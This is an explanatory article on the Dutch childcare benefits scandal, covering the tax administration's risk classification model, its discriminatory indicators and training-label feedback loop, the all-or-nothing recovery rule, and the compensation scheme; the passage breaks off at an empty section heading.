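# Tax officials' deference to algorithmic risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

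## The childcare allowance and the scandal in outline

The childcare allowance is an income-dependent payment from the Dutch state to parents towards the cost of childcare. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters, often over small errors in their paperwork. It stopped their allowance and demanded back sums that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The scandal, known in Dutch as the *toeslagenaffaire*, brought down the government in January 2021 and led to a compensation scheme that is still running. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office that paid the allowance used a self-learning computer model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand, and the scandal has therefore become a standard example of an algorithm doing harm in government.

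### How the allowance works

The allowance dates from 2005, when the Childcare Act took effect. The act aimed to make it easier to combine work with caring for children. A general act on income-dependent schemes (the *Awir*) sets the rules for paying and settling the childcare allowance and the allowances for rent and health care. The fullest official account of both laws is *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the 2024 report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

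Under these rules the state pays the allowance before the final amount is known. A parent applies with estimates of the household's income for the year and of the hours and price of care. The benefits service uses these estimates to set a provisional award, which it pays in monthly advances. The parent must report changes during the year, such as a rise in salary or an extra day of care each week. After the year ends, the service sets the final award using the actual figures, then recovers any overpayment or pays any shortfall.

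A parent can therefore end the year in debt to the state without having been dishonest, for example after a promotion in September. Nine in ten recipients know that reporting changes protects them from receiving too little or having to repay later, according to a government document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications portal. But a self-employed parent cannot know in January what she will have earned by December. The award letters also gave less explanation of the sums than they could have. According to a later document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the service did not send out the first provisional awards in a new format with a fuller breakdown of the calculation until June 2026.

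In 2025 the service paid about 720,000 childcare allowances, worth about €5.14 billion, and dealt with 6.0 million households across all its allowances, according to figures published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. At that scale it depends on automated mass processing, and staff handle only the cases that the automated process cannot.

Parliament gave the job of administering the allowances to the Tax and Customs Administration (*Belastingdienst*), which is part of the Ministry of Finance. This arrangement and the system of advances set the allowances apart from the rest of Dutch social security. The benefits service began in 2005 as Belastingdienst/Toeslagen and later became a directorate within the tax administration. It separated from the tax administration on 1 January 2021 and has since been called Dienst Toeslagen. Tax officials therefore decided on childcare allowance during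 the years of the scandal.

### From the fraud drive to the compensation scheme

Spending on the allowance soon grew faster than the government had expected, above all for childminding, and fighting fraud became one way to limit it. The pressure increased in 2013 with what the press called the "Bulgarian fraud". DutchNews.nl's *Wide-ranging inquiry into discredited anti-fraud strategy begins* (2023) describes how criminal gangs brought busloads of people from Bulgaria to register as Dutch residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits and go home once the money had arrived. The scheme as described did not involve childcare allowance, but the outcry affected the whole benefits system. On 17 September 2013 the cabinet sent parliament a bill for closer supervision, wider powers to fine and prosecute, and stronger debt collection. The law took effect on 1 January 2014. The risk classification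 model had been in use since April 2013, so the new law cannot have been the reason for introducing it.

DutchNews.nl's report on the later inquiry hearings describes two families harmed by the policy. Dulce Goncalves-Tavares was ordered to repay €200,000. The tax office took part of her earnings towards the debt, at times leaving her €250 a month to support her family. It eventually admitted its mistake and apologised. Gerda and Jurgen Deceuninck came under suspicion because they had added half an hour of childcare to one claim and deducted it from a later week. Their children went into care. The report does not mention how the tax office came to look at either family. Other accounts of the scandal often omit this too.

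The affair became widely known in September 2018. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible, resigned in December 2019, and the following year the cabinet decided to compensate the victims. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report a parliamentary questioning committee published in December 2020, found that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021. The questioning committee had established what happened but not why, so the Tweede Kamer set up a full inquiry in February 2022. Its members interviewed more than a hundred victims, held public hearings from September 2023 and reported in February 2024, again blaming all three branches of the state.

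Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. A dedicated organisation within the scheme makes a quick check and then a full assessment, in which staff go through the records year by year and take down the parent's own account. According to the Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a recognised victim receives material damages of 25 per cent of the amount at issue and €500 for every half year that the trouble lasted, with a minimum total of €30,000. For a parent who lost €10,000 and waited ten years, the damages come to €12,500. Adding back the lost €10,000 brings the total to €22,500, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum.

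According to written answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), about 60 per cent of recognised victims received exactly the minimum after their full assessment, and the total paid by the end of 2025 was more than €1.7 billion. The average was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received over €90,000.

The full assessments are almost complete, and the work has moved to parents who say their losses exceeded the standard payment. More than 20,000 had claimed for this additional damage by 1 June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000 claims in total. These figures come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter of 3 July to parliament from the state secretary, Sandra Palmen. She wrote that the committee that used to handle these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. Parents now claim through either an online portal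 or an independent foundation, where they tell their story in person. The cabinet wants to finish by the end of 2027, which looks doubtful. The foundation closes about 300 claims a month and would have to close at least 675 to meet that deadline, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported, and four in five claimants prefer it to the faster portal. The budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The rules are still changing too. Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, described a bill that went to parliament in October 2026 to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipal support.

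### Why the victim counts differ

When the compensation scheme began, the government expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The scheme had recognised 25,900 victims by mid-2022, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report.

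Much of the difference between published numbers comes from their dates. An article that gives about 26,000 victims is close to the 2022 count, which is unrelated to the 26,000 claims for additional damage that the ministry now expects. The count also grew because about 14,740 parents failed the quick check and were recognised only at the full assessment, which gave staff more time and information and parents more room to explain. Children and former partners have their own schemes, so a count of "people affected" can be far higher than a count of parents.

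In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents recognised as victims had received €30,000 or more without being victims. According to NL Times, the report drew on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos. These parents had been recognised because the tax administration had apparently stopped their allowance without first writing to them. Officials had warned from the beginning that a register of outgoing letters listed many of these parents, but successive state secretaries kept the assessors from using it. The government's audit service has since found the register accurate. If NRC is right, no more than about 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims.

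The ministry at first answered that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. In her July letter Palmen went further and called the newspaper's account "onjuist en onvolledig" (incorrect and incomplete). The register, the Ministerie van Financiën argued, proves only that a standard letter went out, and not whether or how the parent replied. A missing letter is also no separate ground for recognition. Assessors look for five signs of bias:

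- the service stopped the allowance without an individual assessment;
- it demanded too wide a range of documents;
- it ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- it failed to ask for more information when something was missing;
- it cut or refused the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

A parent may qualify on several of these grounds at once, and the scheme does not record how many qualified only because of a missing letter. Palmen ruled out reopening the assessments or asking anyone to repay.

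NRC's figure is an estimate by insiders, and the ministry has declined to do the work that could confirm or refute it. A court ruling gives some support to the newspaper's general point. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which relays further reporting by NRC, describes a family that had received more than €690,000. The district court of Midden-Nederland concluded, partly from the letter register, that the tax administration had not treated the family with bias. The lawyer for the children who brought the case expects an appeal. One judgment cannot show how common such cases are, but after this one it is hard to argue that the register has no bearing on who was a victim.

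The total, whichever figure is right, does not show how many parents the model affected, because some lost their allowance years before the model existed. The five signs concern how officials handled a parent's case, and an assessor can find them whether the case began with the model, a tip or an investigation of a childminding agency.

### Choosing whom to check and deciding what they are owed

An office that cannot examine every application has to select some to check, and someone then has to decide what each selected applicant should receive. Selecting applications is a way of allocating staff time, and it can reasonably be based on probabilities because the main burden on a blameless applicant is the inconvenience of a check. Deciding a household's legal entitlement requires evidence about that household.

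Suppose that Noor and Willem Visser, an invented couple, have a daughter in day care and receive €700 a month in advances, or €8,400 over the year. The model ranks their application high enough to send it to a caseworker. The ranking means that applications like theirs have more often contained errors, but it does not establish that the Vissers have made one. The caseworker asks for the contract, the invoices and proof of payment, and the family sends everything except proof of a single payment of €120.

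The caseworker might phone the family, ask for the missing bank statement and leave the award as it is. She might instead reason that the system would not have selected the family without reason, treat the missing statement as confirmation and stop the allowance. Or she might read every page with an open mind, conclude that €120 remains unproven and apply the all-or-nothing rule, a reading of the law under which a small shortfall could cost a parent the whole allowance. In the second and third cases the Vissers owe €8,400, and the file may look the same. A neighbour with the same document missing, whose application the model ranked low, keeps her allowance because nobody asked for it, so selection can be unfair even when every caseworker decides carefully.

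Only the caseworker who took the selection itself as proof showed *deference*, which here means treating a flag or score as the answer to a question the official was supposed to examine. *Automation bias* is a narrower, psychological term for the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is one of several possible causes of deference. An official may also let a flag stand because she has forty files to close by Friday, or because her manager has told her that flagged people are usually fraudsters. Officials can also defer to a flag set by a colleague rather than a machine.

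The model ranked applications for checking, and officials took every decision on the applications it selected. The ministry maintains that the caseworkers among them never saw the score. The usual account of the scandal, in which an algorithm accused families of fraud, leaves out this distinction between selecting and deciding. It is unclear why a check that should have cleared so many of these parents so often ended in a ruinous debt, and whether the model's selection contributed.

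## How the risk classification model scored and selected applications

The benefits service ran the model only on provisional awards of childcare and rent allowances. It wanted to catch errors before parents had received months of advances that they would later have to repay. The best evidence on the procedure comes from letters and reports that the ministry and the Dutch data protection authority published from 2020 onwards, after the service had stopped running the model. These documents differ on several points, including how many applications the model selected each month.

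### One monthly run

When a parent applied or reported a change, the payment system drew up a draft award for the whole year. Once a month, the service turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions and paid the advances. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained in a letter to parliament of 26 November that the model ran just before this monthly step.

Staff first loaded the draft awards into the model, along with the income, household, and care or rent costs they were based on. They added data from other records, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address. The model then gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1, separately for the two allowances. The applications with the highest scores went to caseworkers, who, according to the ministry, did not know the score or the reason for the selection. The other applicants received a decision and the money.

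A high score did not always lead to a check. An automatic filter removed applications where a check would have interfered with a pending objection or complaint. In a second letter, dated 8 December, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) added that the service also skipped applications that a caseworker had recently checked or in which nothing had changed.

When the model selected an application, no decision was made until a caseworker had finished checking it. Suppose the Vissers, the invented couple, add an extra day of care in May, which should raise their monthly advance from €700 to €850. If the model selects the change, they keep receiving €700 until the check is finished. A parent applying for the first time received nothing in the meantime. The wait could last from one month to several, while the childcare centre kept sending invoices. The ministry acknowledged that the delay could put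 a family in financial difficulty, so a check could harm a new applicant even when the caseworker found nothing wrong.

The number of checks depended on how many caseworkers were free, partly because the service wanted to keep these delays short. Most applications scored close to 0, with a mean of 0.05 and more than 90 per cent below 0.2. Because capacity set the cut-off, selection depended on an application's rank by score rather than on a fixed level of risk. If the Vissers score 0.55 and 350 applications score higher, a caseworker opens their file in a month with room for 400 checks but not in a month with room for 300. In a month with few doubtful applications, the service would still carry out as many checks as it had room for, by selecting applications with lower scores.

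The service gave the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a slightly different description of the cut-off. According to the authority's July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the service in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, then used any remaining capacity for the highest scores below that. The two accounts agree as long as there were enough caseworkers to check everything above 0.8.

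The most reliable totals come from the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a study of the model's output that the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022. The study used work orders from the service's case system. Between 2014 and 2019, caseworkers carried out about 92,000 checks on applications the model had selected, involving some 79,000 people. About 66,000 of the checks were on rent allowance and 26,000 on childcare allowance. The records for 2013 were too incomplete to count.

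The 26,000 selected applications average about 365 a month over the 71 months to November 2019. Other official figures are much lower. A member of staff told the authority that caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications a month, and the ministry's 2021 data protection assessment puts the number at about 30. Both figures may describe a particular phase of the model's use. Even the highest figure amounts to only about six in every 10,000 of the roughly 583,000 households that received childcare allowance in a given month. The analysis compares selected applicants with the rest but does not report the outcomes of their checks, so its totals cannot show how often the model was right.

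### How past cases became a score

The ministry's letters describe the model as learning from examples but do not name the statistical method. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's data protection assessment, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), analysts fitted a logistic regression in SAS Enterprise Miner, a commercial statistics package, and turned the result into a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each value of each indicator.

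A logistic regression adds up the weights of an applicant's characteristics and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an example with invented weights, an applicant with no risk indicators has a total of −3.9 and a score of 0.02. Each of three indicators adds 1.5 to the total, so one raises the score to 0.08, two to 0.29 and three to 0.65. A single indicator therefore adds little to the score of an otherwise low-risk applicant, but the same indicator can move someone who already has two others from the middle of the ranking to the top.

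"Self-learning" meant that analysts could refit these weights as new examples came in. Caseworkers and enforcement unit staff proposed indicators in brainstorming sessions. Analysts took past applications, labelled each one "right" or "wrong", and added the data that had been available at the time, a step they called "time travel". The software then calculated which indicators separated the two groups, how much weight to give each and where to set its threshold. For example, if applications with more than ten kilometres between home and childcare had more often been wrong, ten kilometres could become a threshold. Before the final run, employees checked a sample of the results by hand.

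Staff seem to have updated the model's weights less often than monthly, although the ministry wrote that the weights could differ from month to month. The ministry noted in its own assessment that staff did not recalculate the model very often, and the authority obtained eight scorecards for the period from March 2016 to April 2019. People also chose the indicators, the examples and the rule for labelling them.

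According to the ministry's letter of 8 December, nobody can state the effect of a single indicator on the score over time, because the indicators strengthen or weaken one another and removing one changes the weights of the rest. A regression does behave this way when analysts refit it with different indicators, but this is a weaker reason for not explaining a particular version, since each scorecard lists the points for every indicator in use. The letter also described links between indicators. For example, two people registered at an address may be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the model combined the number of registrations with the number of children. An ordinary scorecard only adds points, so a link of this kind requires a combined indicator or an extra term.

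The score was also less exact than its scale suggests. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of error only if the examples used to train the model resemble the applications it scores. Many of those examples were applications that the service had checked because somebody already thought they were risky or, later, because the model had scored them as risky.

### The indicators

For childcare allowance, the indicators included the type of care, such as a childminder or after-school care, and the distance between home and childcare. They also covered the applicant's circumstances, including income, existing allowance debts, whether there was a partner, and the number and ages of the children. Another indicator measured how many hours the partner who worked least would need to work to justify the care requested. The parent's own contribution to the cost was often a strong predictor, because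 caseworkers had found more errors among parents whose contribution was small.

For rent allowance, the model used the rent, the floor area, the number of residents, income, debts and whether the claim was backdated. One indicator was whether the rent was divisible by ten. Actual rents are usually set to the cent, so a round number suggested that the applicant had not copied it from the contract. The rent was divisible by ten in 42 per cent of selected applications and 6 per cent of all applications. Some values lowered the score because they were more common among correct applications.

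Some of these indicators relate more directly to mistakes than others. A rounded rent may itself be an error on the form, while a low income or the absence of a partner is only statistically associated with errors. The ministry confirmed that the model used correlations and that nobody established causes in advance. Staff had also proposed welfare benefits and unpaid health insurance premiums as indicators, but analysts later dropped both.

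### Nationality and the age of the citizen number

One of the indicators was "Dutch nationality yes/no". The ministry gave two reasons for including it. The Bulgarian fraud was in the news while staff were building the model, and employees had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes had trouble with the forms and made more errors. A person with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the service's explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be so in effect.

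The May 2018 scorecard, which the authority obtained, assigned 8 points to one value of the nationality indicator, apparently the absence of Dutch nationality, and minus 1 to the other. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also received 8 points. The ministry's data protection assessment suggests that analysts dropped the indicator because tests had shown that it had no influence on the score. That is hard to reconcile with a nine-point difference five months before they removed it.

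In its letter of April 2022, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) stressed that nationality alone could never lead to selection. The invented scores above show that such an indicator can still determine whether an applicant close to the cut-off is selected. According to the 2022 analysis, a selected applicant would probably have remained in the highest group if one characteristic had been different, because the selected group stood out on many indicators at once. But this argument is based on group averages, which reveal little about applicants near the cut-off. Rescoring the old applications without the nationality indicator would be a better test.

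The Dutch Data Protection Authority began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. That July, the director-general of the tax administration told the authority that the benefits service did not use nationality to select childcare applications for extra checks. The director of the benefits service corrected this in April 2019. In its July 2020 report, the authority found that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. It could establish the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because the service had not documented how it trained the model before that period. The tax administration, however, dated the indicator to 2013.

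The authority found the use of the nationality indicator unlawful because a more precise indicator, combining nationality with residence status, was available. Nationality is relevant to deciding on an allowance, since a foreign national must be living lawfully in the Netherlands to qualify. But the indicator did not take lawful residence into account, so it treated a German registered with a Dutch municipality, or a Canadian with a valid permit, in the same way as someone with no right to the allowance. The authority therefore held that the service did not need to use it. It also found that the unequal treatment was not reasonably proportionate to its purpose, which made the processing discriminatory.

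Residence status, the proposed alternative, would have been better at identifying people with no entitlement. But it may not predict the number of mistakes on forms, which the ministry had used as part of its justification for the indicator. The minister did not raise this objection. He accepted the findings and agreed that nobody had given the indicator a proper, objective basis.

On 25 November 2021 the authority fined the minister €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) divides the fine into €1 million for the nationality indicator, €1 million for the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, and €750,000 for the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The usual maximum for each violation was €750,000, but the authority moved the first two into a higher category because a public body had processed personal data in a discriminatory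 way. It also counted the incorrect statements of 2017 against the minister.

Analysts removed the Dutch nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. According to the ministry, the indicator's influence had declined over the years as the training data came to include more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

Removing the nationality indicator seems to have made little difference to who ranked highest. In November 2019 the service examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, when the childcare model no longer included nationality. Of these applicants, 21.2 per cent did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others. The proportion was also 21 per cent among the childcare applicants whom caseworkers checked after selection in 2015 to 2019. The comparison is rough,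 because a high score did not always lead to a check, but it suggests that other indicators had much the same effect. The ministry had explained that a new indicator could make an older one redundant.

A likely candidate is "age of citizen number", which measured how long ago the authorities had activated a person's citizen service number, the Dutch personal identification number. According to the data protection assessment, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was 2 years among selected childcare applicants, compared with 28 years in the whole population. For rent allowance, the medians were 2 and 22 years. In April 2022, five months after the fine, the ministry acknowledged the connection with nationality and informed the authority.

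The two indicators overlapped only partly. If half of the selected childcare applicants had a number no more than about two years old and only 21 per cent lacked Dutch nationality, then at least 29 per cent were Dutch citizens with a recent number. The ministry did not explain in its letter who they were.

### Whom the model selected

The 2022 analysis compared selected applicants with everyone receiving the allowance, using one run from the middle of each year. These are its averages for childcare allowance:

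| | Selected applicants | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

Based on these percentages, applicants without Dutch nationality were roughly six times as likely to be checked as Dutch applicants, and single parents were about twenty times as likely to be checked as parents with a partner. The disparity was larger for single parents, although public discussion has focused on nationality, for good legal reasons. Neither ratio isolates the effect of one indicator, since the same person could be single, poor and a recent arrival.

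The rent allowance figures follow a similar pattern. Selected households had an average income of €8,971 and spent 56 per cent of it on rent, compared with €16,036 and 13 per cent in the whole population. They already owed the service €4,450 on average. About 31 per cent of the selected applicants did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 7 per cent of all recipients. Across both allowances, about 24,000 of the 92,000 checks concerned people without Dutch nationality.

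The ministry attributes part of this to the design of the allowances. Low-income households receive the largest sums and can therefore build up the largest debts, so a service trying to prevent large debts will check them more often. This is a reasonable argument for checking large awards, but the model ranked applications by their predicted chance of error, not by the amount of money involved. Award size may still have affected the scores through the labels, because analysts classed some past cases as right or wrong by how much the award had changed after a check. If the threshold was a fixed sum in euros, the same mistake would have been more likely to count as an error for a poor household than for a rich one. The ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias in the model.

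### The feedback loop

Whether the model predicted errors or something else depends on what its examples recorded. According to the data protection assessment, analysts used five sources:

- a spreadsheet of cases that staff had gathered by hand since May 2013, with varied and sometimes unrecorded origins;
- applications that caseworkers had approved as low-risk in a pilot project that began in 2016;
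- applications that had been through a manual check;
- cases that the intensive supervision teams had listed as deliberately non-compliant;
- a sample of unchecked applications from 2017, all labelled "right".

The assessment rates the spreadsheet's quality as uneven, especially for 2013, yet the spreadsheet made up a substantial part of the training data. When staff built the model that year, they also used corrected cases from the forerunner of the tax administration's fraud register. Later they added the results of checks on people whom officials had placed on a supervision list and whose applications therefore all went to a caseworker. Officials' earlier suspicions thus helped determine which cases the model was trained on.

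Analysts labelled each manually checked application right or wrong based on the difference between the award before the check and the award after it. These labels did not record why the amount had changed. Until October 2019 caseworkers applied the all-or-nothing rule, so the cause could be one missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Sometimes the parent had sent the documents but the service had failed to record them properly. A correction for any of these reasons could lead to an honest application being labelled wrong.

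In an invented example, caseworkers check 1,000 applications chosen at random, 200 from people who have moved house in the past year and 800 from people who have not. In both groups, 10 per cent of the applications contain a real error. The service's letters often go to an old address, so 40 per cent of the movers do not reply, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The caseworkers stop the allowance of everyone who does not reply. If errors and missed letters are independent, 92 of the movers (46 per cent) and 152 of the others (19 per cent) are labelled "wrong" because they made an error, did not reply, or both.

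The movers make no more mistakes than anyone else, but in these examples their odds of being labelled "wrong" are 3.6 times as high, so a regression fitted to the labels will give a recent move a large positive weight. If movers then make up 600 of the next 1,000 applications selected and reply rates stay the same, caseworkers will correct 352 applications instead of 244. A manager would see the success rate rise from 24 to 35 per cent and might well conclude that the model was improving, although still only one application in ten contains a real error. The new cases then go into the training data and confirm the weight, so the model keeps selecting the people who are least likely to answer letters, even though it has no indicator for failing to answer.

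The strength of this effect in the real model is unknown. The service evaluated the model's technical operation, the handling of cases and the results, but the ministry later judged that the service had reflected too little on the model's purpose and its output as a whole. Evaluating the results alone would not have revealed the problem, because the error in the labels makes the results look better.

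The ministry pointed out that caseworkers had also assessed randomly selected applications over the years, and that these went into the training data. It did not say how many there were. If analysts train a model only on the applications it has selected, the data include none of the many applications it ranked low and too few correct applications from the groups it ranks high. Random selection adds both. According to the ministry, nationality lost its predictive value because the model had more examples of correct applications.

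Random selection does not correct the labels, however. The first 1,000 applications in the example were random, but the movers were still identified as a risk because they had not answered a letter. The 2017 sample avoided this problem because it used applications that no caseworker had checked, so no parent could fail by not answering a letter sent as part of a check. Analysts instead compared the provisional award with the final one and looked at the changes that applicants had reported. They also matched the sample to the population on several background characteristics.

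But the sample covered a single year and supplied only "right" examples, so the mislabelled cases stayed in the training data. Adding 1,000 such examples to the invented case, with movers and others in the original proportions, lowers the movers' odds of being "wrong" from 3.6 to 2.8 times those of the others. To remove the effect, officials would have had to label incomplete files separately, or find out why a parent had not replied before counting the application as wrong.

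### The end of the model

The service stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed its caseworkers to handle a growing number of objections and complaints, which left no capacity for the checks. The management team made the stop permanent in July 2020, concluding that the model did not comply with European data protection law. In particular, the service had not adequately described the privacy risks and the measures against them in a data protection assessment, which had been mandatory since May 2018. It adopted that assessment in March 2021 and piloted a successor model the same year.

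In its April 2022 letter, the ministry concluded that the service should not have used the model in this form. By then it had also learned that other teams had used the scores for their own investigations, which contradicted part of what it had told parliament the previous December.

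## How a selected application became a debt or a penalty

Caseworkers in the intensive supervision teams checked the selected applications. They lowered or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, according to the benefits service's 2024 study of its own files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* ("Results of the study into the consequences of manual handling"). For childcare, that means between 15,600 and 18,200 of the roughly 26,000 selected applications.

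Lowering a parent's allowance can be fair. A parent who claimed four days of care a week but used three is entitled to less, and she is better off learning this in May than a year later. The average recovery was 45 per cent of the childcare allowance, so many parents kept part of theirs. But under the procedure and the rules, a parent could also end up owing thousands of euros because a bank statement was missing.

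### The query letter and the reminder

The caseworker began with the information the service already held. If that was not enough, she sent a query letter asking for documents such as the childcare contract, the invoices and proof of payment. The parent usually had four weeks to reply. If the parent sent everything, the caseworker could leave the award as it was, change it or stop it. If the parent sent only some of the documents, or nothing, the law required the caseworker to send a reminder and allow a second period to reply. She could stop the allowance only after that period ended.

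In several of its work processes, the service stopped the allowance earlier by sending a "stop-reminder" letter (*stop-rappel brief*), which both reminded the parent of the missing documents and ended the payments. Suppose the Vissers, the invented couple, receive a query letter on 1 March and have not replied by 29 March. A lawful reminder would give them until 26 April and continue their €700 a month until then. A stop-reminder letter gives them the same four weeks but ends the payments at once, so they have to pay for April's childcare without the allowance. If they reply in time, the service restores the allowance retroactively. But a parent who reads that her allowance has ended may well conclude that the decision is final and that replying is pointless.

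The service revised this procedure for the intensive supervision teams in mid-2016 and planned to correct its other manual checks by January 2020. It is unclear how much practice changed. In a sample of childcare allowances that the model had selected and caseworkers had then stopped, 92 parents had received a query letter. Of these, 88 had not replied in full, and only six of the 88 had received a reminder.

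When a parent did not reply, a phone call could often have shown whether she had invented her costs or was still waiting for papers from her childminding agency. In the 2024 study, telephone contact counted in the parent's favour because it gave her a chance to explain.

### What the parent had to prove

The general act on income-dependent schemes obliges applicants to supply all relevant information when the service asks for it. Parents claiming for childcare needed a signed written contract stating its duration, the hourly rate, the total number of hours, and the child's name, address and date of birth. They also had to show that the child had attended for the hours claimed and that they had paid for those hours, including the part of the cost that the allowance did not cover.

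In a case that reached the highest administrative court in 2011, a parent had receipts, but their total did not match the allowance paid to the childminding agency, and few of them corresponded to cash withdrawals. Each receipt gave a month but no date, and there was no record of hours. An official could reasonably have doubted this claim, but the service came to treat far smaller defects in the same way. According to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry, a missing signature or an incorrect date of birth could be enough for the service to decide that a parent was entitled to nothing.

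This conclusion depended on the parent having the burden of proof. Any gap in the file counted against her, whatever its cause, and the service did not have to show that a child had stayed at home or that an invoice was false. It is reasonable to require an applicant to document her claim, because she knows more about her childcare than the state does, but she did not control all of the evidence. A parent could lose her allowance because her childminder kept no timesheets, even if nobody doubted that the child had been there.

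Parents could object to a decision, and some succeeded. In the 2024 study's sample of 600 childcare applications selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and the service conceded in 46 of these cases. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of different outcomes, so these figures do not give the success rate for all selected applications. Objections were rare overall, as the nearly 93,000 applications selected for both allowances led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

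### The origin of the all-or-nothing rule

The Childcare Act listed the requirements but did not specify what a parent should lose for failing one. The general act did not settle the matter either, so the service had to interpret the law itself. In December 2009 an employee wrote a memo about parents who did not pay their own contribution, for example because the childminder accepted less than the agreed fee. The memo concluded that these parents had no right to any allowance and gave two arguments, one based on a dictionary and one on arithmetic.

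The law calls the allowance a *tegemoetkoming*. The employee, citing the Van Dale dictionary, took this to mean a partial reimbursement. If the parent pays nothing, the state reimburses the whole cost, which the law does not provide for.

To illustrate the arithmetical argument, suppose a year of care costs €10,000, the allowance covers 84 per cent, or €8,400, and the childminder waives the remaining €1,600. The care has then really cost €8,400, so the allowance is recalculated as 84 per cent of that, or €7,056. If the childminder again waives the parent's share, the cost falls to €7,056 and the allowance to €5,927. After *n* recalculations the allowance is €10,000 × 0.84^(*n* + 1). It falls below €24, the smallest amount the service paid out, after 34 recalculations.

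The series reaches zero only if the childminder also waives every new contribution. It stops at the first step for a parent who has paid most of her share. If she has paid €1,480 of the €1,600, the care has cost €9,880 and the allowance should be €8,299.20. She returns €100.80 to the state, which brings her spending to €1,580.80, exactly 16 per cent of the cost. The memo's calculation therefore does not justify taking the whole allowance from a parent who has missed one payment.

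The service sent the memo to the state advocate, the lawyer who advises the government. He replied on 18 December 2009 that an unpaid contribution could justify a lower allowance, but that officials had to assess the circumstances of each case. He also thought it arguable (*pleitbaar*) that the service could provisionally set the allowance at zero, provided that parents then had a chance to show that they had borne costs.

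The service chose the strictest course the advice allowed. It did so because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, according to *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of the Tweede Kamer's questioning committee. It later applied the same rule to administrative shortcomings, which were not the subject of the memo, and the highest administrative court accepted the service's interpretation.

Under a separate provision, Article 26 of the general act, a person whose allowance the service has revised owes the resulting sum "in its entirety". The service and the court took this to mean that officials could not reduce the recovery because of a family's circumstances. This did little harm when the revision was small, but when the entitlement was set to zero, the parent owed everything she had received.

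Officials knew of a milder alternative to full recovery, which was to reclaim only the unpaid contributions. In October 2012 they warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, that full recovery from clients of a childminding agency called Appelbloesem would leave many parents owing one or two years' salary. On 17 December he agreed to the milder option. Two days later the court upheld full recovery, and his officials advised him that it was now the only legal option. The service began collecting the debts in June 2013, two months after it started using the model.

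### What a missing €120 could cost

The Vissers' childcare also costs €10,000 a year, of which they pay €1,600 themselves. The caseworker decides about the €120 they have not proved they paid at the end of the year, after the service has paid all twelve advances.

If the caseworker bases the allowance on the costs the parents can prove, as the service has done since the end of 2019, they repay €100.80. Under the all-or-nothing rule they repay €8,400, which is 70 times the amount in question. The money has already gone to the childcare centre, so the parents must repay it from their income or savings. If the caseworker finds a similar gap in each of the two previous years, the debt rises to €25,200.

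The rule was harshest on poor families, because the allowance covers more of their costs. A wealthier couple with the same childcare bill and missing receipt, but an allowance covering only a third of the bill, would owe about €3,333. The model mostly selected parents with low incomes, so the parents the service checked most often also had the most to lose from a small error.

The timing of the check also affected how much a family had to repay. If the caseworker stops the Vissers' allowance at the end of June, they owe €4,200 for the first half of the year and have to pay for childcare themselves for the rest of it.

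Some families' debts exceeded €100,000, according to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry. Milton Moreira Moreno testified that he went to work at fourteen because his household would otherwise have had nothing to eat.

The rule required the same result even when a caseworker examined every document carefully, so a very large debt is weak evidence that the caseworker trusted the algorithm's selection too much.

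### The intent or gross negligence label

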